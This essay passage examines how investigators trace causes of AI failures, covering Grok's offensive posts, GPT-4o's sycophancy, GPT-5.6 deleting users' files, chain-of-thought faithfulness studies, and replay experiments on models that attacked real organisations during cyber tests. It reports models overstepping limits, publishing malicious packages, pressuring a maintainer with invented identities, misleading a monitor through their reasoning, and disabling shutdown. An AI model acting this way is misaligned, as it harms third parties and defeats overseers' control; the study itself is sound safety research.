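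xAI also said that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that Wccftech quotes. This is true of the update, which changed code and instructions, but it isn't true of the failure. The old instructions may well explain why Grok praised Hitler on July 8 and not on July 6. They don't explain why this model responded to a request for blunt, engaging replies by praising Hitler, when a model with different training might have produced rude jokes. Someone could check by giving other models the same instructions and the same threads.

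On July 12, Musk himself blamed the training. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative (2025) reproduces the post). A foundation model is the large, general-purpose model that a product runs on. Three days earlier, he had said the problem was that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". All of these explanations could be partly right, since a compliant model trained on bad material might behave acceptably until it receives bad instructions. But each cause would need a different repair, and xAI's statement covers only the instructions.

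xAI removed the old code, restructured the whole system and published a new system prompt. If the offensive posts then stopped, any of these changes could have been responsible, so the repair doesn't establish what caused the posts.

### Why GPT-4o flattered people

The fault in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, was in its weights. An update completed on April 25 made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about 24 hours.

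OpenAI first explained briefly, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The programmer Willison (2025) called this "relatively thin", but he compared the follow-up, published a few days later, to a good postmortem of an outage. The follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more detailed and more tentative. OpenAI had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

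A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose training scores each reply with a weighted average of the main signal $M$ and users' feedback $F$:

$$R = (1 - w)M + wF$$

A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Two separate changes each add 0.2 to the weight $w$.

| Changes made | Weight $w$ | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
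|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| either one | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| both | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours flattery over the candid reply only when both changes are made, so a team that tested them separately would find nothing wrong. Each change is a cause under the but-for test, because removing either one would make training favour the candid reply again.

This may be what happened to GPT-4o, but the rollback can't confirm it because it removed every change at once. Three changes allow eight possible versions of the model, and the rollback compares only the version with all three and the version with none. That comparison is strong evidence that the cause was somewhere in the update, but it doesn't show whether the thumbs-up reward mattered more than the memory change, or whether either mattered at all. OpenAI had tested the changes individually before combining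 them, but it had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, so those tests could have missed the effect. To find the cause, the company would have had to train more versions with some of the changes left out and measure how much each one flattered people, but it described no such experiment.

Before the rollback, OpenAI also reduced the flattery by editing the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27. It said that this mitigated much of the harm. But an instruction can suppress a behavior that came from training. If OpenAI had stopped there and named the old prompt as the root cause, the success of the fix would have seemed to support that explanation.

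The explanation is most convincing about the decision to release the update. The new version did well in evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later said this was the wrong call. The counterfactual here is simple, since users would not have received this version in April if the company had listened to those testers. OpenAI promised to let such concerns block a launch in future and to add tests for sycophancy. Both fixes are sensible even if its theory about the rewards is wrong.

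### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI investigated a learned habit much more thoroughly in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The failure was very minor, but it came from training, so the investigation is a useful comparison with GPT-4o.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A later analysis found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response as they did elsewhere:

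$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

This is only a correlation, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore compared training outputs that answered the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs with creature words. Fantasy games can't explain this result because the task was the same, but other differences between the outputs might. For example, those with creature words may also have been more playful in general.

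The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, but mentions of goblins also became more common outside it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It proposed a loop in which training rewarded playful outputs, some of which mentioned goblins, and developers then used model outputs as examples for further training. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 did find many with goblins and gremlins.

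What happened after the first fix supports this. OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often, as expected if most mentions came from that setting. But GPT-5.5 never had the setting and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. That shouldn't have happened if the Nerdy instructions were the whole cause, but it makes sense if the habit was already in the training data, because GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the problem. In the meantime, the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

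OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The real test is whether a model trained this way stops mentioning goblins, but OpenAI reports no such result in the postmortem. Even if the model did stop, it would be unclear which of the two changes had worked. OpenAI also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins. Still, it compared several kinds of evidence and made a prediction that can be tested on later models, which is more than it did for the far more serious failure of GPT-4o.

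In July 2026, OpenAI gave a much less detailed explanation after GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this most commonly happened when users had given the model full access to their computers without a sandbox, which limits the files a program can reach. In these cases, the model tried to change a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, but made what Sottiaux called an "honest mistake" and deleted the folder itself.

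The missing sandbox explains why a wrong command could do so much damage. Calling the deletion an "honest mistake" defends the model's intentions but doesn't explain why it issued the command. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI had documented related behaviour in testing before the release, so a fuller explanation would also have to cover why the company thought its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI said it would add more safeguards and promised a postmortem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

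### One cause per incident

Companies choose which failures to publish postmortems for. Two studies instead collected many incidents and counted their causes, and both had to decide how to handle incidents with several causes.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 at a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Engineers attributed 94 incidents (60%) to the inference engine, the software that loads a model and processes requests, most often because a request timed out. They attributed another 31 to infrastructure such as faulty machines, 25 to model configuration, and 6 to operations, which includes missing or badly set alerts.

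If an incident had several contributing factors, the engineers chose whichever appeared earliest in its summary. This rule is easy to apply consistently. When engineers relabelled a sample of 31 incidents, the agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the rule can produce high agreement even if the chosen factor doesn't explain the failure, because the order of factors depends on how the summary's author told the story. The first factor may be the one that somebody happened to notice first.

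The study's other figures suggest that this leaves out a lot. Automatic monitoring missed 41 of the 156 incidents, yet only 6 appear under operations, the category for delayed detection. Poor monitoring probably made many of the others longer or worse, which would make it what aviation investigators call a contributing factor. Ranganathan and colleagues clearly saw this, since they recommend better monitoring, but a manager who looked only at the four totals would spend nearly all the money on the engine.

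Many of the labels were also never tested by checking whether a fix worked, as an ordinary postmortem would do. In 75 incidents, almost half, engineers took no action or just watched until the problem went away. When they did intervene, the evidence was sometimes stronger. For example, after they changed how the service handled long-running requests, one customer's rate of timeout errors fell from 2.72% to 0.47% in a month. This is a before-and-after comparison for one customer chosen as an illustration, so the study claims only an association.

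Nearly all of these incidents produced error codes, whereas a request that got a flattering reply from GPT-4o would have counted as successful. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examines failures closer to GPT-4o's, in 150 incidents from systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs while passing every health check. Engineers took 4.2 days on average to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

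Paul and Nandy classified each incident by where it originated. Retrieval, the search for documents that a model uses in its answer, was the most common origin with 38 incidents, followed by text generation (31), tools (29), coordination between components (28) and the connections between them (24). Classifying by origin is better than classifying by the first factor in a summary, because the origin at least refers to the order of events. However, in 34% of incidents the failure grew as it passed through other components, and the counts show only where it began.

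At one company, a scheduled job replaced the model that indexed documents for search but not the matching model that processed users' questions. Searches began to return irrelevant documents, and the system used them to write fluent but wrong answers for nine days, until a user complained. This counts as a retrieval failure, but the harm also depended on a text generator that answered from irrelevant documents and on the lack of any check between retrieval and generation.

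Paul and Nandy tested such a check, along with other safeguards, on a system they built with six components. They introduced 23 kinds of fault and ran each 100 times with and without each safeguard. Checks on output quality between components caught 73% of the silent failures. Cutting off a component after repeated errors reduced the average number of components that a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Only the safeguard differed in each comparison, so the lack of a safeguard can be as much a cause of an incident as the fault that started it. None of the five categories counts missing safeguards.

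The totals also can't show how often engineers look for a cause and fail to find one. The researchers included only incidents with a documented root cause analysis, so all 150 have a cause.

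## Can a system's stated reasons explain what it did?

After the Tempe crash, investigators had to ask the operator what she had been doing, and other records contradicted part of her answer. AI agents seem to leave better evidence. Many write a chain of thought before each action, so the transcript contains something like a running explanation, written before anyone knew there would be an inquiry. If the clinic's model had written "the calendar accepted the booking" just before its email, most readers would take that as the reason for the false confirmation.

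They might be right, but nothing guarantees that the sentence describes the computation behind the email or influenced it. The network produces its chain of thought one token at a time, just as it produces the email. In 2026 Anthropic published a causal account that relied on sentences like this, and withdrew it less than six weeks later.

### How Anthropic's account changed

The failures happened during security tests rather than ordinary use. To measure its models' hacking ability, Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that block such behaviour in its products. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. But a configuration error in an environment that an outside firm had built left the internet accessible, and several models broke into the systems of real organisations.

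Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

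Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (reported in Fortune, 2026), meaning that the fault lay more in how people had set up the tests than in the models' behaviour. It argued that the false statement in the prompt had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was part of a simulation. The main evidence that the models believed this was that they repeatedly wrote it.

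The July account already contained reasons for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then argued that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Anthropic also remarked that a human participant who had gone to the same lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

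On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they were on the real internet. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew the July interpretation and said it regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now reported *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. In August, it had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed.

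Anthropic still considers the configuration error the proximate cause. If the tests had been sealed off from the internet, no outside organisation would have been harmed. The correction addresses a different question, which is why the models carried on instead of stopping once there were signs that their targets were real. On that question, the July account failed the test of rivals because it relied on the models' own explanation without comparing it with others. The correction is more credible because it is unwelcome, since a reckless model is harder to fix than a misconfigured test environment.

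### Questioning the models

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed by showing each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. In its chain of thought during the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real for about 1% of actions, attributed it to the simulation for 72%, and didn't address whether it was real for 27%.

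The gap is very large, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, while the original model was working on a task and mentioned the matter only in passing. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should discount realistic details, because test designers add them on purpose.

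How far it should discount them depends on whether the clues are independent. Suppose a model starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and each clue is three times as likely on the real internet. After ten independent clues, the odds that the internet is real are

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 3^{10} \approx 59$$

or 59 to 1. But if one thorough simulation would reproduce all ten clues together, they count for little more than a single clue. So the 79% figure alone doesn't prove bias. The stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test to find out, and that when strangers' security scanners installed its package, it wrote them off as scripted actors in the exercise.

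The research model allows a better comparison because it deliberated about this question for a long stretch of its run. In its chain of thought during that stretch, it classed 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy classed 66% of the same evidence that way, which is a smaller but still large gap.

Anthropic also questioned the models directly by cutting a transcript off at some point, inserting a question from a human, and sampling the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan to publish the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero around action 1,400, when it published the package. The figure later rose to about 40%, after the transcript had been condensed for the second time to save space. Anthropic mentions no new evidence at that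 point, so the answers may have depended on how the record was worded as well as on what had happened.

The answers also depended on the supposed audience. When investigators described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model plays down its concerns when communicating with humans, though it says the effect isn't large. However, calling a note private may itself hint that there is something to confess, so neither figure is a safe measure of what the model believed.

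Some answers contradicted each other. When Mythos 5 said there was a chance of real harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it reversed its answer and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% at most. Anthropic points out that two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of the same belief.

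Opus 4.7 contradicted itself in a different way. When questioned, it answered 89% of the time that its target was a real company and 75% of the time that it had authorisation to access the system. When investigators asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The concession is correct, but it doesn't show that the model had worked this out during the attack, because the question may have prompted reasoning that was absent from the original run. Similarly, the research model conceded at least some bias in every answer, but only after the questioner had pointed out that it was accepting signs of a simulation and explaining away signs of reality. A model that tends to agree with people would give the same answer.

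Anthropic acknowledges that the wording of a question matters, since Mythos 5 often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?" The company also relied on other AI models to classify the answers and chains of thought, and its staff could not check all of these judgments. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both conditions. This supports the comparison of 27% with 13% more than that of 79% with 1%, because the latter figures come from two different kinds of text.

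The questioning is therefore better evidence that the model's statements were unreliable than of what caused its behaviour. The case that the model was reckless rests more on its actions, including those in edited replays, where stronger signs that the situation was real changed what it wrote but hardly changed what it did.

### Planting a known cause

Nobody knows for certain what caused Mythos 5's behavior, so nobody can score its chain of thought for accuracy. Researchers get around this by supplying the cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a good explanation should mention the hint.

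*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that hints often swayed models without appearing in their chains of thought. Models trained to reason at length mentioned the hints more often, but still less than half the time. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the hint was a black square next to one of the options. The best non-reasoning model mentioned it 3% of the time, and three reasoning models mentioned it between 17% and 35% of the time. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, across six kinds of hint.

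Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. An AI grader judged that the hint's role was acknowledged in the chain of thought in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was not consistently higher for larger models.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key and 53.9% of those attributed to a Stanford professor. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. This is worrying for investigations of long runs, in which an agent constantly rereads its own earlier decisions. If those decisions influence the next one, the chain of thought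 may be especially unlikely to mention that influence.

These figures depend heavily on the grader. A second method, combining a keyword search with a panel of three AI judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hints, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the first grader. A model can mention the professor without relying on the professor, and graders distinguish the two differently. Young's result of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 also doesn't prove progress since the earlier 39%, because Young used more explicit hints and a different standard of acknowledgment.

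A keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The choice of grader can't easily explain a difference this large. An investigator who has only the message sent to the user is missing most of what the model wrote about its reasons.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful because it omits a hint that influenced the answer. A chain of thought compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so the omission may make it incomplete without making it false. In their experiments on small models, the hint test marked at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. Yet when they replaced such chains with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model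 and type of hint, so the text had been influencing the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

They also sampled repeatedly. With a professor's hint, one model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. This supports their view that single samples leave things out, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of mentioning the hint, then

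$$1 - (1-p)^{16} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.13$$

so a typical chain of thought could omit the hint seven times out of eight. The other two models stayed below 50%, and for two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly helped.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the text worthless. But an incomplete explanation of a failure can be as misleading as a false one if it leaves out the cause. Cruise's first statement about its taxi, for example, was accurate but misleading because of what it omitted.

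The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that on easy questions, two large models often kept writing out reasoning after their activations already indicated a settled answer. On hard questions the reasoning looked more genuine, and when the text changed course, the activations usually shifted too. This is encouraging for investigators, because the failures that most need explaining often come from long, difficult tasks.

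Training can make chains of thought less reliable. If developers reward a model for how its reasoning reads, it may learn to write acceptable reasons without changing what it does. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but disclosed in August that it had accidentally trained on chains of thought in a fraction of its runs. An investigator would want to know whether that had happened to the model in question.

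### Driving models that give reasons

Some driving models now take in camera images, write a sentence or more of reasoning about the scene, and produce a path for the vehicle to follow. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that this reasoning should directly control the path, and reports that further training improved the consistency between the model's reasoning and its actions by 37%. If this worked well enough, a company could answer "why did it pass the bus?" by quoting the reasons the model wrote.

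In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a driving model's stated decision controls its path. They kept the images fixed, replaced the stated decision with a different one, such as "nudge right" instead of "nudge left", and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the original decision and, for scale, compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether each model's path ended on the side it had stated when the decision was left unedited. The table gives the results for three models on the same set of recorded drives.

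| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision, relative to blanking the cameras | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's statements predict its path well, and on a second dataset they matched it in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet rewriting the statements affects the path less than in the other two models. The images and driving instructions probably determine both the statement and the path, just as falling air pressure causes both the barometer's drop and the storm. Alpamayo-1.5's statements influence its path the most of the three, but they predict its direction no better than chance.

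These results need two qualifications. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change to compare against, and the rewritten decisions still moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about two metres on average, which matters on a road. The test of direction may also be harsh on the Alpamayo models, because their statements include slight nudges around obstacles, and on a bend the road could determine which side the path ends on.

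Manalu and colleagues also erased the object the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the images and ran the model again. The new text no longer cited the missing object, so the stated reasons do depend on the scene. But the new path didn't always match the new text.

Other work supports this. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the written reasoning barely changed how well driving models planned, while removing data about the vehicle's own motion and route made their planning much worse. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about which objects affect a vehicle's behaviour. The best answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at adjusting their paths, but with so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

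All of these tests used recorded or modified scenes, and none examined a failure on the road. They do show that a driving model's sentence can be accurate without affecting what the model does, and that an inaccurate sentence can still affect it. An investigator would have to check both the sentence's accuracy and its effect before using it to explain a crash.

### How much weight to give a stated reason

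Despite their findings, Anthropic's investigators still trusted chains of thought and follow-up answers more than edited replays or readings of activations. Their reason was that researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. The July account showed that familiar evidence can still be inaccurate, but there are better arguments for their view. Chains of thought take almost no effort to collect, anyone can read them, and they often contain facts that no other record does. For example, Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website, which rules out the explanation that it thought its target was a simulation.

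The contents of a chain of thought are generally better evidence than its omissions. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package might be a real attack, and it computed its next steps from text that included that sentence, so the possibility did come up. If it hadn't mentioned the possibility, the omission would have proved very little. Reasons that excuse an action need more checking than either a stated concern or an omission, because a model can produce them whether or not they affected what it did.

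Anthropic tested an automated monitor, itself an AI model, on the transcripts and found that a model's stated reasons could both mislead the monitor and help it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements about a simulation led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. It did not flag the actions alone.

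Investigators can read the record of actions and form a view of what happened before reading the system's stated reasons. They can then treat each reason as they would a witness's claim, by asking what else should be true if it is correct. If Mythos 5 carried on because it mistook the internet for a simulation, clear evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it, and an experiment can test that.

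## What can experiments on the model show about the cause?

Investigators can put Mythos 5 back at the moment of decision, give it better evidence that the internet is real, and see what it does. Nobody can do this with a pilot or a driver. In Tempe, police repeated the SUV's approach to a person with a bicycle, but the driver in the reenactment knew what to look for. A language model can face the same moment again without memory of the first time. Its weights don't change during a run, and everything else it carries from one step to the next is text in the transcript. A copy that receives the first 66 steps is therefore in the same position the original was in before step 67.

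A *replay experiment*, or resampling, has five steps:

1. Choose a decision point shortly before the action that needs explaining.
2. Write down the rival hypotheses, and what each one predicts if some fact in the transcript were different.
3. Change that fact and leave the rest of the transcript alone.
4. Run many continuations from the original version and many from the edited one, since one of each would prove little.
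5. Compare how often the action occurs.

If the edit is clean, the third step is an intervention in Woodward's sense. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on such investigations, says they require at least the full message history and a copy of the files the model was working on, both saved beforehand. Nobody can save the live websites the model visited, so in longer replays a second AI model writes plausible replies in their place. This also prevents a replayed attack from reaching anyone.

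### Why Opus 4.7 attacked a real company

Anthropic replayed three of the incidents from its security tests, in which the models ran without its products' safeguards. The clearest results concern Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company after writing that its website was real. Investigators tested whether the model would have stopped if the company had looked more like an established business, or if something had indicated that the model had no permission.

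| Edit to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to get past a login, or scanned | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

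These percentages look like fractions of 48. If each condition had 48 replays, the first two rows differ by a single run, so further proof that the company was real made no detectable difference. The notice made a large one. The excess risk ratio for its absence is

$$\frac{69 - 23}{69} \approx 0.67$$

Out of every 69 replays that acted against the company, about 46 (a ratio of 0.67) would not have done so with the notice present. Investigators chose which replays got the notice, which rules out confounding. But if the notice sometimes causes the model to act against the company, 0.67 is only a minimum. For the more harmful actions in the third column, the ratio is 0.90.

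The 0.67 can't be the missing notice's share of the blame, because the same calculation gives 1 for the missing prohibition, and shares can't add up to 167%. The ratio also doesn't show whose omission matters. The company had no duty to post a notice for a machine it had never heard of. The people who wrote the prompts could have listed the systems that were in scope, but they didn't do so in any of Anthropic's four incidents.

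The table doesn't show what the notice changed inside the model. Anthropic concludes that the attack appeared to depend on a belief that it was authorised, which fits the table. However, questions about ownership or permission appeared in the model's reasoning in only 1.5% of replays, so "belief" may be too strong a word. A model that avoids whatever a nearby sentence forbids would produce the same results in all four rows. Investigators could test this explanation by adding a notice that forbids something else, such as copying the site's images.

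The figures also come from one decision point in one transcript. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and Anthropic analysed the one with the most aggressive actions.

### What would have stopped Mythos 5

Replays of Mythos 5 counted against Anthropic's first explanation, that the model attacked because it mistakenly believed the systems around it were not real. Investigators added signs that the systems were real just before the model committed to publishing its malicious package. The share of replays in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. If the mistaken belief had caused the attacks, they should have become rarer as the belief weakened.

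The belief may still have influenced the model's actions. In another version, investigators added a line stating explicitly that the host was a live machine on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by the route it had planned, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Strong evidence that the host was real had not been enough to stop the original plan, but being told so outright was. The model apparently continued as long as a simulation remained possible, which is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake.

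Anthropic also suspected that Mythos 5 carried on partly because it had already started. Investigators inserted a message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task, and varied how many of the model's own turns came between the message and the decision.

| Turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
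| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it replayed. But perhaps any instruction has less effect as more text follows it, regardless of the subject. Filling the gap with unrelated text would distinguish the two explanations. The difference hardly matters to an operator, because either way a rule stated once at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions may have little effect by the end.

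Replays can also expose a good outcome as luck. The unreleased research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and a reader of the transcript might credit it with caution. When investigators restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every stretch of ten actions brought a fresh, independent chance of 5.5%, the model would have had roughly an even chance of stopping within 120 actions:

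$$1 - 0.945^{12} \approx 0.49$$

If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Investigators edited the same model's transcript and found a cause that would be easy to remove. The test environment had shut down the research model's assigned target. Investigators changed the instructions to let the model end a task without penalty if it had a valid reason to think the environment had failed. When the replay started at the point where the model discovered that the target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, after the model had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. The lack of a way to quit was therefore a contributing factor, and perhaps in other incidents too. In the incident that Anthropic found in August, an early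 version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, failed because of a configuration error, and tried seven more times.

### The UK institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a government department, had an incident in July 2026, also during a test rather than ordinary service. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, published that August, models acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst one, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected it.

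The August report listed contributing factors before any replays. The model was persistent, the task was very hard, the internet was open, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and no instruction ruled out deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within its scope. The runs provide a natural comparison for this last factor, because in some of them the model had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still behaved the same way. The faulty prompt was therefore not necessary for the behaviour, but it may still have made the behaviour more likely. Comparing how often the behaviour occurred in the two kinds of run would show whether it did.

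In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the replays from just before the model submitted the malicious code. Because the transcript was so long, the software periodically condensed it into a summary, and the researchers added up to 16 corrections to that summary. These stated, for example, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that real people would suffer the consequences, and that these people were outside the authorised targets. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of correction, from none to all 16.

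Mythos 5 attacked no less often as the factual corrections accumulated, and with all 16 in place it continued in all 25 replays. (A model that stopped 10% of the time would still continue in all 25 about once in every 14 sets of replays, so the true rate could be a little below 100%.) But when the researchers stopped to ask, after only about four corrections the model said more often than not that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope.

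Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "do not attack", and the model continued in 3 of 25 replays. They emphasise those three, and it is worrying that a model ignores an explicit order 12% of the time. But the other 22 replays are more important evidence about the cause. The prohibition usually worked where 16 corrections had not, much as it did with Opus 4.7. Even the correction saying that the maintainer was not an authorised target had not been enough, so this model seems to respond very differently to a description of the scope than to a ban on an action.

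The original summary also called the people involved "personas", and its wording suggested that parts of the outside world were simulated. The researchers replaced this language with neutral terms in every replay, so their results can't show how much it helped start the attack. They do show that the attack could continue without it.

Järviniemi and colleagues diagnose "motivated reasoning", which is much the same as Anthropic's diagnosis of biased reasoning. They collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument favoured carrying on. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable models did, which counts against the idea that it wasn't capable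 enough to recognise them as invalid.

That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers knew the maintainer was real, so they might have missed flaws in arguments for the correct answer. A fairer test would add cases where the person really is part of the exercise and have graders judge the arguments without knowing which case they came from.

### Misalignment or a mistake?

An engineer whose model deleted some monitoring software needs to know why before deciding what to do about it. If the model was clumsily trying to make a program run faster, requiring a user's approval for destructive commands may be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around that requirement. *Model forensics* is the investigation of which explanation is right. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action *misalignment* if the system knew the action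 violated what the user wanted and took it anyway, and a *mistake* if the system caused harm without realising it.

Investigating first is worthwhile because alarming behaviour has often turned out to have a mundane cause. The essay describes ten examples. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed to allow it. This looked like self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models had been given conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority, which should not have happened if the cause were a drive for self-preservation.

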